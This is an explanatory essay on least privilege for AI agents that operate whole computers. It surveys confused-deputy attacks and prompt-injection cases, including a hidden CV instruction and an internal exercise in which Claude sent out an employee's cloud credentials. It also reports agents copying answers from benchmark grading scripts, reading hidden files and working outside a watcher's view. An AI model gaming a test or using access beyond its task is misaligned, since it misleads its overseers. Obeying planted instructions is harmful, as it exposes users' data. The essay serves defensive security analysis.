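# Least privilege and AI agents that use whole computers

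## What least privilege means for an agent with a computer

Least privilege is the computer security rule that a program, or a person using one, should have only the access that the task requires. A program that prints payslips, for instance, should be able to read the payroll but not change it. The rule took shape in the 1970s, when many people shared one machine and a program did only what its programmers had written.

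AI agents fit that picture poorly. An agent is a language model running in a loop. It receives a goal in ordinary language, proposes an action, receives the result and proposes the next action. Software called the harness carries out the actions and applies any limits the developer has set. Some agents can choose only from a short list of purpose-built functions. Others operate a whole computer through a command line, a file system, a browser or the screen, and many developers say that agents work best this way. This broad access also increases the damage an agent can do if the model errs or an attacker gains control of it, so it matters whether least privilege can still work for such a program.

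Saltzer and Schroeder gave the standard statement of the rule in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), where they wrote that every program and every user "should operate using the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Their main reason was to limit the damage from an accident or error. They added that when fewer programs hold a privilege, fewer can interact in unforeseen ways, and there are fewer to audit if someone suspects misuse. The military practice of "need to know" applies the same idea to people.

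One of their examples of divided authority is an airline booking system. A reservation clerk can make and cancel bookings, while the staff who board a flight can also print its passenger list. Even if it has no reason to suspect the clerk, the airline may withhold the printing function so that police requests for a list go to the right level of management.

Least privilege was one of eight design principles in Saltzer and Schroeder's paper. Two of the others usually accompany it: access should start from nothing and grow by explicit permission, and the system should check every access to every object. Saltzer and Schroeder offered all eight as warnings rather than absolute rules. In their view, a design that breaks one deserves careful review until its designers have either dealt with the danger or shown that it is unimportant. By that standard, giving an agent broad access is not always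 a mistake, but it needs a justification.

### Permission, authority and names

The word "privilege" is ambiguous in a way that matters for agents. Miller and Shapiro's *Paradigm Regained* (2003) distinguishes a program's permission, which is what it may do to the objects it can access directly, from its authority, which is every effect it can cause, either directly or through its permitted dealings with other programs. In their example, a program named Alice may read the system's password file and a program named Bob may not. If Alice sends Bob copies of the text, Bob has the authority to read the file without having permission. Miller and Shapiro found it unclear which of the two Saltzer and Schroeder meant to minimise, and thought the difference enormous.

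Authority is a more useful measure than permissions for an agent. Suppose an agent isn't permitted to log in to a company's live server, but can edit a script that the company's deployment system later runs there. A list of the agent's permissions would show no access to the server, even though the agent can change what the server does by editing the script.

Most authority on an ordinary computer comes from the user's account. When a program opens a file on Unix, it gives the operating system a name, such as "notes.txt", and says whether it means to read or write. The operating system checks what the account running the program may do with that file, then allows or refuses the request. The program presents no credential and doesn't choose which right to use. *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) calls this ambient authority, meaning authority that is "exercised, but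 not selected, by its user". The paper compares it to doors without keys, which open for anyone entitled to pass.

The drawback of this convenience is that every program a user starts can access everything the user's account can. Miller and Shapiro use the card game Solitaire as an example. It needs to draw in its window, respond to clicks and perhaps save a game to one file. On common operating systems, it could also search the player's email and send it elsewhere without exploiting any bug, because the system would be working as specified.

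They trace the problem to the way programs receive names, using two Unix commands that both copy a file:

- `cp foo.txt bar.txt` hands the copying program two pieces of text. The program must find and open the files itself, so it needs the power to open any file the user might have named.
- `cat < foo.txt > bar.txt` has the command line open both files first and pass the program two open channels. The program needs nothing more, although on today's systems it still runs with the rest of the user's authority.

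An agent is in the same position as `cp`, but to a greater degree, because an instruction such as "fix the login bug" does not name any files. The agent has to search for the relevant ones, so it must be able to read many that turn out to be irrelevant.

### The confused deputy and prompt injection

Excess authority can do harm even when a program follows its instructions exactly. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) describes the classic case, in a lightly altered account of events about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare offered customers a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run. A customer could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. The compiler also recorded usage statistics in its own file in a directory called SYSX, so Tymshare had given it permission to write to any file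 in that directory.

The company's billing records were in SYSX too. A customer learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the destination for debugging output. The compiler passed the name to the operating system. The operating system found that the compiler had a licence for that directory and opened the file, and the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

Hardy considers the obvious fixes and finds that none of them works. The compiler could refuse to write outside the customer's directory, but customers had good reasons to send output elsewhere. It could refuse any name in SYSX, but some people had legitimate access there, and no directory had that name when programmers wrote the code. Blocking the billing file by name would leave other sensitive files exposed, and someone would have to revise the compiler whenever a new one appeared.

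Hardy's diagnosis was that the compiler drew authority from two sources, the customer who ran it and the licence from Tymshare, and could not indicate which one it was relying on for a given write. He called it a confused deputy because it acted for someone else and mixed up whose authority it was using. Tymshare added a way to switch between the two sources, but soon found applications that needed more than two. Hardy's preferred remedy was the capability, an unforgeable token that names a resource and grants specific rights over it.

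An agent that reads other people's text is the same kind of deputy. It holds its user's authority while reading web pages, documents and messages from people who don't have that authority. The Tymshare customer could supply only a file name, in a place meant for file names, whereas someone who writes to an agent can put a whole instruction anywhere in the text.

Security researchers use the term prompt injection for text that makes an agent act for an attacker, whether the text is placed in material the agent reads or pasted in by a deceived user. Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, reported an early demonstration by Riley Goodside, who asked the language model GPT-3 to translate a passage into French. The passage was an instruction to ignore the request and produce a silly phrase instead, and GPT-3 did so.

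Later cases have more at stake. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), written by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, describes a recruiter who uses a model to score job applications. A candidate hides a line in a CV telling the model to approve it for interview. This is indirect prompt injection, since the candidate never has access to the recruiter's system and only writes text that the system later processes.

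David C compares the attack with an older one on databases, in which an attacker types a command into a field meant for data. Database engines handle commands and data differently, so programmers can prevent this older attack by marking a value as data, which the engine will never execute. A language model has no such division, because it predicts the next piece of text from all the text so far, including both the user's request and the stranger's CV. Training and labelling can make an attack less likely to succeed, but David C doubts that any fix will remove the risk, and calls the models "inherently confusable". The practical advice is to assume that an attack may succeed, and to judge its impact by what an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools, which depends on the agent's authority.

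An attacker can also trick the user into giving the agent a harmful instruction. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes an internal exercise of this kind in *How we contain Claude across products* (2026). A researcher emailed an employee a ready-made prompt and asked for help running it. The prompt mixed ordinary-looking setup steps with instructions for Claude to read the file holding the employee's cloud credentials and send the contents to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs. A filter that looks for text at odds with the user's wishes would have found nothing, because the instruction really did come from the user.

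### The ways an agent can act

What an agent can reach depends partly on the interface it acts through. The narrowest interface gives it typed tools, a fixed catalogue of functions that have declared inputs and that the deployer has approved in advance. The model names a function and fills in its inputs, and the harness runs it. In *Is Bash All You Need?*, Mak, Suresh and colleagues (2026) built a catalogue like this for a simulated software company, with 54 functions for its online services and six for files in a workspace. An agent restricted to this catalogue can do only what those 60 functions do. But a single function that sends any text to any address is enough to leak whatever the other functions can read.

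Programmatic tool calling keeps the catalogue but lets the model write a short program around it. The model can write a loop that calls a function a hundred times and keeps only the results that matter, instead of requesting each call separately. Anthropic offers the feature partly to reduce the intermediate data the model has to process. In the version that Mak and colleagues tested, the program ran in a restricted form of Python and could act on the outside world only through the catalogue's functions. As long as that restriction holds, the agent can affect only what it could with typed tools, though it can do more in a single step.

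A shell is a command line, such as bash, through which an agent can run any program on the machine or write a new one, so it has no fixed catalogue of tools. Unless its access is restricted, the agent has the ambient authority of the account it runs under, which usually includes the user's files, the network, and any passwords or keys that other programs have stored where the account can read them. A deployer can limit this access and still give the agent a shell. One of the shells in the Mak study, for example, worked only over a shared workspace and had its own guardrails. In that study, agents with only a shell outscored agents with typed tools. The study recommends a shell where the deployer can isolate it, and programmatic tool calling where security rules require a fixed catalogue.

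The remaining interface is the screen. The model receives screenshots and returns clicks and keystrokes, so it can use applications that have no command line. A variant works only inside a web browser. Anthropic's *Tool combinations* describes one that adds functions for reading a page's text and filling in its forms, so the model doesn't have to find everything by its position on the screen. With screen control of a user's own desktop, the model can do nearly everything the user could do by hand, including acting on any website where the user is already logged in, without needing a password.

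### A bug fix on a developer's laptop

Let R be everything an agent can bring about, directly or indirectly, and N everything its task needs. The agent's excess authority is R \ N, the part of R outside N. Least privilege requires R \ N to be empty and R to include all of N, since an agent that lacks something in N cannot finish its task.

Suppose a developer asks an agent to fix a bug that a customer reported. The agent works through a shell on the developer's laptop, under the developer's account, and can also control the screen. The laptop holds the developer's email, keys to the company's cloud servers, and a browser with several logged-in sessions.

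| Resource | What the fix needs | What the agent can do |
|---|---|---|
| Bug report | Read this one | Read and answer any report open to the developer |
| Project code | Read it, change a few files, run the tests | Change or delete all of it, including the scripts that build and release the product |
| Other files | Little or nothing | Read and alter the developer's personal and work documents |
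| Network | Perhaps download a software package | Send any data to any address the laptop can reach |
| Cloud keys | Nothing | Read, change or shut down whatever the keys control |
| Email | Nothing | Read it, and write to anyone as the developer |
| Browser sessions | At most, the site that hosts the code | Act as the developer on every logged-in site |

Real products start close to the right-hand column. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, runs on the user's machine with access to files, shell and network, and Anthropic says that coding agents have limited usefulness without that access. The University of Vermont, in *Claude Code Permissions & Sandboxing*, warns its users that the program comes with no file restrictions configured. Once a user approves a prompt or the program runs a shell command, it can reach protected university data and authentication keys. Anthropic also supplies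 a sandbox that enforces limits on what the shell can access. By default, the sandbox allows writing only in the project's directory, but it allows reading across the entire computer except for certain denied directories.

The items in the last three rows give the agent authority well beyond the laptop. Cloud keys may control machines that serve thousands of customers. An email account can receive password-reset links, which the agent can use to get into accounts the developer isn't logged in to. Counting the files on the disk would miss most of this authority.

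An agent with only the access it needs can still do harm. Its blast radius, the most damage it could do if it erred, misbehaved or fell under an attacker's control, includes misuse of that access. An agent confined to the project code can still write a flaw into that code, and the flaw will reach customers if nobody catches it in review. The agent also has to read the bug report to do its job, and the report is an obvious place for an injected instruction because a stranger wrote it.

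## The case for giving an agent a whole computer

Developers give agents this much access because they think agents do better work with it. Katelyn Lesse, who leads the team behind Anthropic's developer platform, said in the 2025 talk *Evolving Claude APIs for Agents* that "you should just give Claude a computer and let it do its thing". Anthropic had published the same principle that September with its kit for building agents. As Knowledge Atlas' *Building Agents with the Claude Agent SDK* summarises it, Claude needs whatever tools a programmer needs.

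Other companies agree. Xu, Zhang and Arunachalam (2026), in *From model to agent*, describe how OpenAI connected its models to a hosted computer, and write that a shell makes a model "dramatically more powerful". Carey and Carroll, writing for Cloudflare, which runs other companies' software on its network, say in *Your agent needs a computer, not a container* that the most capable agents each get their own computer. The developer Philipp Schmid makes a stronger case in *How Foundational Models Became Superhuman in Bash* (2026), which he wrote after removing every tool from an agent except a shell and a viewer for images and other media.

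Anthropic, OpenAI and Cloudflare all sell environments of the kind they recommend, so they have a commercial interest in the conclusion. Schmid's essay promotes no such product. The argument they share rests on five premises:

- Useful work includes steps that nobody can list in advance.
- A shell lets a model combine programs that already exist.
- Developers train models heavily on code and command lines.
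- An agent has to run its work and check the result.
- Much software has only a screen interface.

### Steps that nobody listed

Anthropic's documentation defines an agent as an application that completes a task by "planning its own steps". A developer who writes a catalogue of tools has to do so before the agent has made its plan. *You're starving your agent* (Werner, 2026) gives an example of a plan that the developer did not expect. Werner asked an agent to measure the distances from a house to nearby schools and shops, and to make a flyer from the results. The agent installed a Python library for geographic calculations, fetched data from a government service and produced a PDF. When Werner called the flyer ugly, the agent installed different software and made a better one. Werner had predicted none of these steps and had not heard of the software that made the second flyer.

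A missing tool can stop a task. Bechard, Marquez Ayala and colleagues (2026), in *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation*, asked agents to order an iPad through ServiceNow, a system that companies use for internal requests. One agent used typed tools that let it find the iPad in the product catalogue but not place an order, so it opened a support ticket and failed the task. Another agent used a shell to send requests directly to ServiceNow's programming interface. Its first attempts failed because of badly formatted data and wrong addresses, but it then wrote the data to a temporary file, tried other addresses and placed the order.

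This doesn't show that every catalogue will fail. Bechard and colleagues used publicly available catalogues without extending them, and a developer who noticed the gap could have added an ordering function. The breadth of the tools also matters more than their number. The ServiceNow catalogue had 83 tools, while the one for ERPNext, a system for running a business, had only seven. But those seven could create, read, change or delete any type of record, and agents with typed tools came closest to the others on ERPNext. Tools that broad also give an agent more authority.

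### What one script can replace

One of Schmid's examples shows what it means to combine programs. A test fails only some of the time, and the developer wants to know which past change to the code introduced the fault. The agent writes a shell script that works as follows:

1. It makes a separate working copy of the project in a temporary directory, so the developer's own files stay as they are.
2. It uses Git, the program that records the project's history, to pick a version halfway between the current one and one known to work.
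3. It runs the test on that version with five different random seeds, and counts the version as good if fewer than three runs fail.
4. It repeats the halving until Git has found the first bad version, then prints a shortened report and deletes the copy.

For a history of 128 versions, this takes about seven rounds and 35 test runs. The model reads only the report at the end.

A fixed catalogue would have needed functions for making the copy, moving between versions and running a test with a chosen seed. A designer could easily miss the seed. The sample typed tool for running tests in the published version of Lesse's talk accepts only the name of a file or directory, so an agent couldn't use it to set the seed. With a test function that accepted a seed, an agent could do the whole search through typed tools, though it would have to request each run separately. Programmatic tool calling would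 remove those separate requests, but it couldn't supply an input that the designer had left out.

Schmid's script, as published, also contains a mistake. It reports the version Git checked out last, which may be the last good version instead of the first bad one. The log at the end of the report should include Git's correct answer, so a careful agent could notice the mismatch. A developer would have to fix such a mistake only once in a catalogue, but an agent that writes a new script for each task can make it again.

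Both Schmid and Bechard et al. appeal to Rich Sutton's essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), which holds that general methods that benefit from more computation eventually beat methods built by hand. Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team does the same in a talk published by AI Engineer. The lesson may well predict which agents will perform best, but it has no bearing on how much authority they should have.

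### Training, checking and screens

The shell's advantage depends partly on training. According to Xu and colleagues, OpenAI trains its models from GPT-5.2 onwards to propose shell commands. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) acknowledges that bash wasn't designed for agents, but recommends it because Claude can already use it and keeps getting better at it. Schmid had advised developers only a few months earlier to give agents separate tools for reading and editing files, because a careless command could corrupt a file or flood the model with output, but now thinks that models are good enough, and harnesses provide enough protection, for developers to drop most of those tools.

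This premise describes how companies currently train models, which they could change. Developers also train models to call typed tools, and *CLI-Anything* (2026) mentions large-scale training of this kind for DeepSeek-V3.2. If such training catches up, familiarity will be a weaker reason to choose a shell.

A more lasting reason to give an agent a computer is that it needs to check its work. An agent that can run its own code can find out whether the code works, and a command line returns the evidence in a form that a language model can use directly. *Terminal Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that work through command lines, lists error messages, logs, comparisons between file versions, and exit codes, which show whether a program succeeded or failed. The benefit extends beyond programming. In *Computer Environments Elicit General Agentic Intelligence in LLMs*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues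 (2026) asked a model for three sentences about medieval history that had the same number of characters and shared no words. The model wrote a short program to count the characters and find repeated words, then revised its sentences until they passed.

A shell helps less with work that an agent can't easily check by running a program. In *Building Agents With the Claude Agent SDK*, a workshop for developers, Anthropic's Thariq Shihipar contrasts code, which an agent can compile and execute, with research, where checking may depend on the quality of the citations.

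The case for screen control is that much software offers no other interface. Anthropic's *Build production agents with computer use* promotes it for applications "that were never built for automation". Recent work has reduced the need for it. *CLI-Anything* describes a method for turning screen applications into commands, keeping the screen as a fallback and as a display for people. *CUAWright* (2026) gave an agent only a shell, even for web and desktop tasks, and found that it did better than agents restricted to the screen. In both cases, the agent still has a general computer.

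### A computer, or the user's computer

The claim that an agent needs a computer is easy to confuse with the stronger claim that it needs the user's own computer, with the user's files and logged-in accounts. The weaker claim covers only a shell, a file system, and the freedom to write and install programs. In the previous section's notation, it puts a general computer into N, the set of things the task needs. The stronger claim implies that nobody can separate N in advance from everything the user can reach.

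Werner writes that Claude Code differed from other agents only in having access to "your entire authenticated computer" through a shell. In *2025 LLM Year in Review*, Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, similarly values Claude Code for running on the user's machine with the user's "private environment, data and context". He thinks OpenAI was wrong to concentrate on cloud containers. Anthropic also sells this kind of access. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Lets Claude Use Personal Computers to Complete Tasks* quotes the company's promise that Claude can do "anything you'd do sitting at your desk".

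Most of the premises support only the weak claim. A model can combine programs, run tests and use its training on command lines just as well on a newly created machine as on a personal laptop. Schmid's script needs the project, its history and whatever the tests require, but nothing from the developer's email. The agent that made Werner's flyer worked in a Linux sandbox, so Werner's best example doesn't require the user's computer either. Cheng and colleagues gave models a nearly empty container with internet access. To predict the properties of chemicals from their names, one model installed Java and a program that converts the names into molecular structures. Nobody had listed either for the task, and neither gave the model access to anyone's private data. Most of the models they tested scored higher with the container, though the smallest did worse in four of six subjects.

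The unpredictability of the work gives some support to the strong claim, that an agent needs the user's own computer rather than an empty one. An agent may unexpectedly need a public software library or a private document. It can download the library onto an empty machine, but it can read the document only if the owner has given it access, and a request such as "find out what we agreed with this supplier" may lead through email, notes and several shared folders. Software that can be used only through a screen gives similar support when it runs only on one office machine, or only in a browser session where the user has already logged in. Even then, the agent needs only that program or session, not the rest of the laptop.

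Convenience is probably the better argument for using the user's machine. Someone has to prepare a separate computer by copying the project, installing its dependencies and arranging access to each service, whereas a developer's laptop already has all of this. VentureBeat reports that Anthropic's desktop product needs no keys or terminal setup, only the user's permission for each application, and quotes a spokesperson saying that "it uses what's already on your machine". This saves effort, especially for people who have never configured a server, but it doesn't show that the task needs everything on the machine.

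Carey and Carroll give an example of the weak claim that is similar to the bug fix in the previous section. Their agent receives a copy of the project, a file containing the bug report, a shell and one typed tool for replying to the person who reported the bug. It can reproduce the fault, change the code and run the tests. The setup doesn't give it access to the developer's email, cloud keys or browser sessions. Anthropic's Cowork falls between the two claims. According to Axios' *Anthropic's Claude advances on more office worker tasks* (2026), the user gives Claude access to a chosen folder, where it can rename disorganized downloads or turn screenshots of receipts into a spreadsheet.

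Several advocates of general access advise against acting on the strong claim, or at least against an unrestricted shell. Shihipar recommends isolating agents from personal machines and from environments that contain credentials for live systems. Xu and colleagues warn that unrestricted internet access can expose data, and OpenAI's containers limit that access. Anthropic notes that a shell gives the harness "only a command string", which has the same form whatever the action is. It suggests dedicated tools for actions that are hard to reverse, so that the harness can identify the action and ask the user before it runs.

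### The comparison with human developers

Companies already give broad access to people whose work they can't predict. Werner points out that even a new employee who will only adjust the styling of web pages gets a $3,000 laptop, because nobody knows exactly what the job will require. Interns have tighter restrictions and can't release code, touch live systems or spend money. Werner accepts that these restrictions prevent accidents but says they also make interns less useful, and describes a senior engineer as largely "someone with fewer restrictions".

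A new employee, however, normally gets a separate laptop and account, rather than the use of the manager's laptop with the manager's email open. An administrator can limit or close the employee's account, and it identifies the employee in the company's records. The comparison with a new employee therefore supports giving an agent its own computer and account. An agent on the user's machine acts under the user's name, and someone reading the records later may be unable to tell which of the two did something.

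Employees are also accountable in ways that agents aren't. They can lose their jobs or reputations, and employers often give them more access once they have proved reliable. An agent faces no such consequences, so responsibility falls on the people who built, deployed or used it. The best reply is that agents are easier to monitor. Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* (2026) describes a hosted service that records every model call, tool call and result, which is far more detail than most employers have about their employees' work. A full record makes it easier to find the cause of a mistake and avoid repeating it, but people may see the record too late to prevent the first mistake.

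Speed makes that delay more harmful. The same Anthropic article reports that Notion, a maker of workplace software, runs dozens of agent tasks in parallel. Notion's staff described a prototype that cut about twelve hours of work to twenty minutes. At 36 times the usual pace, colleagues have little time to notice an error before the agent builds on it. The number of copies matters too. Carey and Carroll expect hundreds of millions of agents to run at once, and later billions. Many would use the same few models, so a planted instruction that deceives one agent would probably deceive others, whereas a scammer who writes to a thousand employees has to deceive a thousand different people. Uniformity also helps defenders, since a developer who corrects a model or harness can update every copy.

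People fall for planted text too. In the Anthropic exercise where Claude sent out an employee's cloud credentials, the attacker first had to deceive the employee (InfoQ, 2026). A person following the same instructions by hand might have leaked the same file. But a developer who found a request for the company's cloud keys inside a customer's bug report would probably see that it came from a stranger, while a language model is more likely to mistake it for part of the user's request.

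Companies also restrict senior staff and people they trust. The airline in Saltzer and Schroeder's example kept passenger lists from a reservation clerk it had no reason to suspect, and many software companies require a second engineer to approve a change before it reaches customers, however senior its author is. These limits slow work down, but employers accept the delay where a mistake would be expensive.

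Limits that are too tight can also defeat their purpose. Clinton (2026) warns in *Zero risk isn't the job* that when a company refuses requests to use agents, employees connect them anyway and the security team can't see what the agents do. Clinton writes from experience as Anthropic's deputy head of information security. This is a good reason to offer staff an approved agent that can do useful work, but it doesn't settle whether that agent should run on their own machines.

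Werner finally advises deciding on the restrictions first and then giving the agent as much freedom as they allow. For example, the agent could have a full computer but no access to live systems. This still differs from least privilege, because Werner bases the limits on the harm the owner wants to rule out, while Saltzer and Schroeder base them on what the job requires.

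## How well agents work with a shell, typed tools or a screen

Advocates of general access say that it makes agents better at their work. The most direct test so far supports them. Mak and colleagues, most of whom work at Microsoft, gave two models the same office tasks through five interfaces, with the same task text, basic prompt and stopping rules:

- typed tools alone
- programmatic tool calling over the same typed tools
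- a shell alone
- a shell plus the typed tools
- a shell plus a directory where the agent could save scripts and reuse them on later tasks

The models were Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and the tasks came from two benchmarks. TheAgentCompany has 174 tasks set in a simulated software company with a chat service, a file store, a code-hosting site and a project tracker. In one task, the agent checks CVs in the file store against hiring requirements in the chat. Another model plays the agent's colleagues, and small programs award partial credit for each milestone. APEX-Agents has 480 tasks from investment banking, management consulting and corporate law, such as reviewing a contract or preparing a valuation in a spreadsheet. A language model grades the results against a list of criteria.

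The table gives the average scores, with 95% confidence intervals in parentheses and the estimated cost of running the model on one task.

| Interface | TheAgentCompany, Opus 4.8 | TheAgentCompany, GPT-5.5 | APEX-Agents, Opus 4.8 | APEX-Agents, GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typed tools | 44.9% (38.7–51.0), $1.20 | 45.3% (39.3–51.3), $0.66 | 41.1% (37.4–44.8), $0.73 | 39.8% (36.1–43.4), $0.52 |
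| Programmatic tool calling | 52.9% (46.8–59.1), $0.64 | 45.1% (39.2–51.2), $0.54 | 40.1% (36.5–43.7), $0.61 | 37.8% (34.2–41.5), $0.48 |
| Shell | 69.4% (63.7–74.9), $0.37 | 67.1% (61.4–72.7), $0.56 | 48.5% (44.9–52.2), $0.48 | 44.6% (40.8–48.3), $0.40 |
| Shell and typed tools | 67.2% (61.3–73.0), $0.55 | 66.3% (60.3–72.2), $0.60 | 47.2% (43.5–50.8), $0.60 | 45.5% (41.8–49.3), $0.42 |
| Shell and saved scripts | 67.1% (61.2–72.7), $0.35 | 66.4% (61.0–71.8), $0.61 | 46.9% (43.3–50.7), $0.50 | 45.9% (42.2–49.7), $0.44 |

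The models scored 21.8 to 24.5 points higher with a shell alone than with typed tools on TheAgentCompany, and 4.8 to 7.4 points higher on APEX-Agents. With the shell alone, they also used 19% to 72% fewer tokens, the units of text that a model processes and a developer pays for. Adding typed tools or saved scripts to the shell did not detectably change the scores.

The shell's lead was much more consistent on TheAgentCompany than on APEX-Agents. Counting each task once for each model, agents on TheAgentCompany did better with the shell than with typed tools in 161 of 348 cases and worse in 15. On APEX-Agents they did better with the shell in 220 of 960 cases and worse in 144, so a bank or law firm that kept typed tools would see its agents do worse on some tasks and better on others.

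### Why programmatic tool calling fell short

Programmatic tool calling is the most interesting of the five for least privilege, because the model can write code but still can't access anything outside the catalogue. But it scored below the shell with both models on both benchmarks. When Mak and colleagues compared results task by task, the average gap was 21.2 points on TheAgentCompany (95% interval 17.0 to 25.5) and 7.7 points on APEX-Agents (5.2 to 10.2).

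Its scores were close to those of ordinary typed tools. They were 3.5 points higher on TheAgentCompany (interval 0.8 to 6.2 higher) and 1.5 points lower on APEX-Agents (interval 3.9 lower to 0.9 higher). It cost less than typed tools in every case, but it was cheaper than the shell only for GPT-5.5 on TheAgentCompany, by two cents a task.

Programmatic tool calling lets a model combine many steps in one script, as a shell does, but it narrowed the shell's lead only slightly, so something else must explain most of that lead. One possible explanation is that these scripts fail more often. On TheAgentCompany, only 65.2% of the programs that agents wrote for programmatic tool calling ran successfully, compared with 92.1% of shell calls. Mak and colleagues suggest that models have trouble coordinating several tools in one program and handling failures partway through.

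The catalogue of typed tools may also help explain the shell's lead. The 60 functions that Mak and colleagues wrote for TheAgentCompany cover what the tasks call for, but the shell could reach parts of the same services that the functions left out. Agents with only typed tools mostly failed because they left work incomplete or had problems with access or the environment. A developer could fill some of the gaps in the catalogue by adding functions, which would probably shrink the shell's lead.

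The shell's advantage was greatest in software engineering, while in corporate law all five interfaces scored about the same. A script can rename a hundred files or move data between two services, but it helps less with deciding what a contract clause means.

The shell also gave agents ways to cheat. During development, Mak and colleagues saw agents with a shell download the benchmark's public grading scripts and copy the answers. Others read the files that defined the simulated colleagues instead of asking them for information. The researchers blocked network access to the scripts and encrypted the files before the runs they report. Otherwise, the shell's scores would have included credit for work the agents hadn't done. The agents found these shortcuts without an attacker's help, using access that came with the shell but that no task required.

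### When a narrower tool does better

A shell can also work much worse than the alternatives. *Testing if "bash is all you need"* (Goyal, 2026) compared three agents that answered questions about issues and code changes from GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Goyal wrote the article for Braintrust, which sells software for testing AI systems. Some questions were simple, such as how many open issues mention the word "security". Others asked the agent to find reports of bugs that someone later claimed to have fixed.

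One agent queried a database in SQL. Another used a shell to search the same data stored as files, and the third had only basic tools for searching and reading those files.

| Agent | Correct answers | Cost | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQL | 100% | $0.51 | 45 seconds |
| Shell | 52.7% | $3.34 | 401 seconds |
| File tools | 63.0% | $3.89 | 126 seconds |

The agent with the shell wrote elaborate commands, but they didn't make up for the form of the data. The agent had to work through about 68,000 files, whereas a database can count matching records with one short query.

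Some of the gap came from faults in the test. Commands that should have taken milliseconds ran into a ten-second limit because the shell program was slow at looking up so many files. Five of the expected answers were wrong or ambiguous, and the shell agent sometimes lost marks for finding more valid results than the answer key contained. The data had also loaded incorrectly. The gap narrowed significantly after Braintrust and Vercel, a web-hosting company, fixed these problems, so the figure of 52.7% understates what a shell can do.

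Goyal then gave an agent a shell and the database. The agent queried the database in SQL and checked the result by searching the files. It consistently scored 100%, while the agent with SQL alone occasionally made mistakes on repeated runs. The checking roughly doubled the number of tokens used.

SQL did well here because an agent with only the SQL tool can run almost any query on the database but can't open other files or send email. The seven broad functions for ERPNext in the study by Bechard and colleagues had a similar advantage over larger catalogues of specific functions. A developer who knows where the relevant data is can often give an agent a general way to query it without giving it access to a whole computer.

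Vercel's own experience suggests the opposite, though the evidence is limited. Its internal agent, d0, answers employees' questions about company data by writing SQL. ZenML's *Simplifying Text-to-SQL Agents by Removing 80% of Tools* (2025) describes how Vercel replaced d0's 18 specialised tools with two, one for running shell commands and one for running SQL. The success rate rose from 80% to 100%.

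Vercel measured those rates on only five queries, so the old version answered four correctly and the new version answered all five. The improvement isn't statistically significant, although ZenML says it is. If the two versions were equally reliable and one of the ten runs failed, the failed run would be the old version's half the time.

The savings in time and tokens are more persuasive. The average query took 77 seconds instead of 275 and used 37% fewer tokens. The old version failed one query after 724 seconds and 100 steps, while the new version finished the same query in 141 seconds and 19 steps. But ZenML notes that Vercel may have moved to a better model at the same time, and that the approach relied on clear documentation of the company's data.

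Vercel removed most of d0's tools without giving it broad access to the company's computers. The shell ran in a sandbox that held the documentation files, and the old version already had a tool for running SQL. Vercel says d0 queries the company's data warehouse through a read-only schema. The new d0 therefore has a broad interface but limited authority.

### Adding tools or a shell to screen control

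Screen control is broad but slow. Installing an extension in a code editor takes at least four actions on the screen, for example, and one call to a suitable typed tool. Jia, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *OSWorld-MCP*, tested how much such tools help. They took 361 desktop tasks and let agents choose at each step between acting on the screen and calling one of 158 typed tools. (MCP is the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools.)

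The tools helped most when a model was poor at using the screen. With a limit of 15 steps, they raised the score of OpenAI's o3 from 8.3% to 20.4% and that of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro from 7.4% to 20.5%. Claude 4 Sonnet was already much better with the screen, and its score rose from 30.2% to 35.3%, or from 40.1% to 43.3% with a limit of 50 steps. These models are from 2025, so their scores are a poor guide to what current agents can do.

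The way Jia and colleagues made the tools may also have given those tools an advantage. They had o3 write code to solve the benchmark's own tasks, and turned 72 working solutions into candidate tools. Reviewers then removed tools that fitted only one task, but the rest may still suit this benchmark better than a set of tools written in advance would suit the work of an office.

The harness normally showed the model only the tools for the application in use. When Jia and colleagues offered Gemini 2.5 Pro all 158 tools at once, its score fell from 20.5% to 15.5%, which they attribute to the length of the descriptions. Shuffling the list raised the score to 22.7%, so the order alone could account for a difference of a couple of points. Showing a model only the tools its task needs can therefore improve performance for reasons unrelated to security.

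*MYPCBENCH* (Jang, Jang and colleagues, 2026) instead added a shell to screen control. Of these benchmarks, it is the most relevant to the stronger claim that an agent needs the user's own computer. It simulates the desktop of one fictional person, Michael Scott from the television series *The Office*, with 17 web applications already logged in, 2,398 emails and 1,812 bank transactions. The 184 tasks resemble requests people make to personal agents. In one, the agent must check that a colleague is among the user's chat contacts and then send her $100.

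A shell made little difference for three of the four models tested with and without one. GPT-5.5's average score, with partial credit, rose from 50.5% to 54.1%. GPT-5.4 mini gained 1.3 points, and the larger of two Qwen models gained 3.5. Jang and colleagues ran each task only once in each condition and draw no conclusion from changes of this size. The smaller Qwen model fell from 20.2% to 7.0% because it kept mixing up the formats for shell commands and screen actions.

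GPT-5.5's small gain depended on brief advice in its prompt to use the shell for reading files and calculating, and the screen for whatever the user had asked it to do. In a preliminary run without this advice, GPT-5.5 scored about 24 points lower with the shell than with the screen alone. It tended to find an answer through the shell and stop without making the change the user wanted. The advice improved performance, but it was not a security limit because it did not prevent the agent from changing data through the shell.

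The Claude models, which Jang and colleagues tested only with both tools, sometimes fetched data directly from an application's programming interface and never opened the application. They lost marks for this partly because many grading criteria required a visible action. Users who wanted only a fact might not mind, but those who asked for a file would still want it. The habit also matters for security, because a person watching the screen would not see what the agent was doing through the shell.

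### Restricting the interface and restricting authority

Many of these comparisons change both the interface (the form in which an agent expresses its actions) and the agent's authority at once. Least privilege limits authority, and a broad interface does not in itself violate it.

The breadth of an agent's interface can differ completely from the breadth of its access. An agent with a shell in an empty sandbox with no network connection can run any program without affecting anything outside. An agent with a single typed tool may have a narrow interface, but if the tool runs any command on a company's live database, the agent can delete the company's records.

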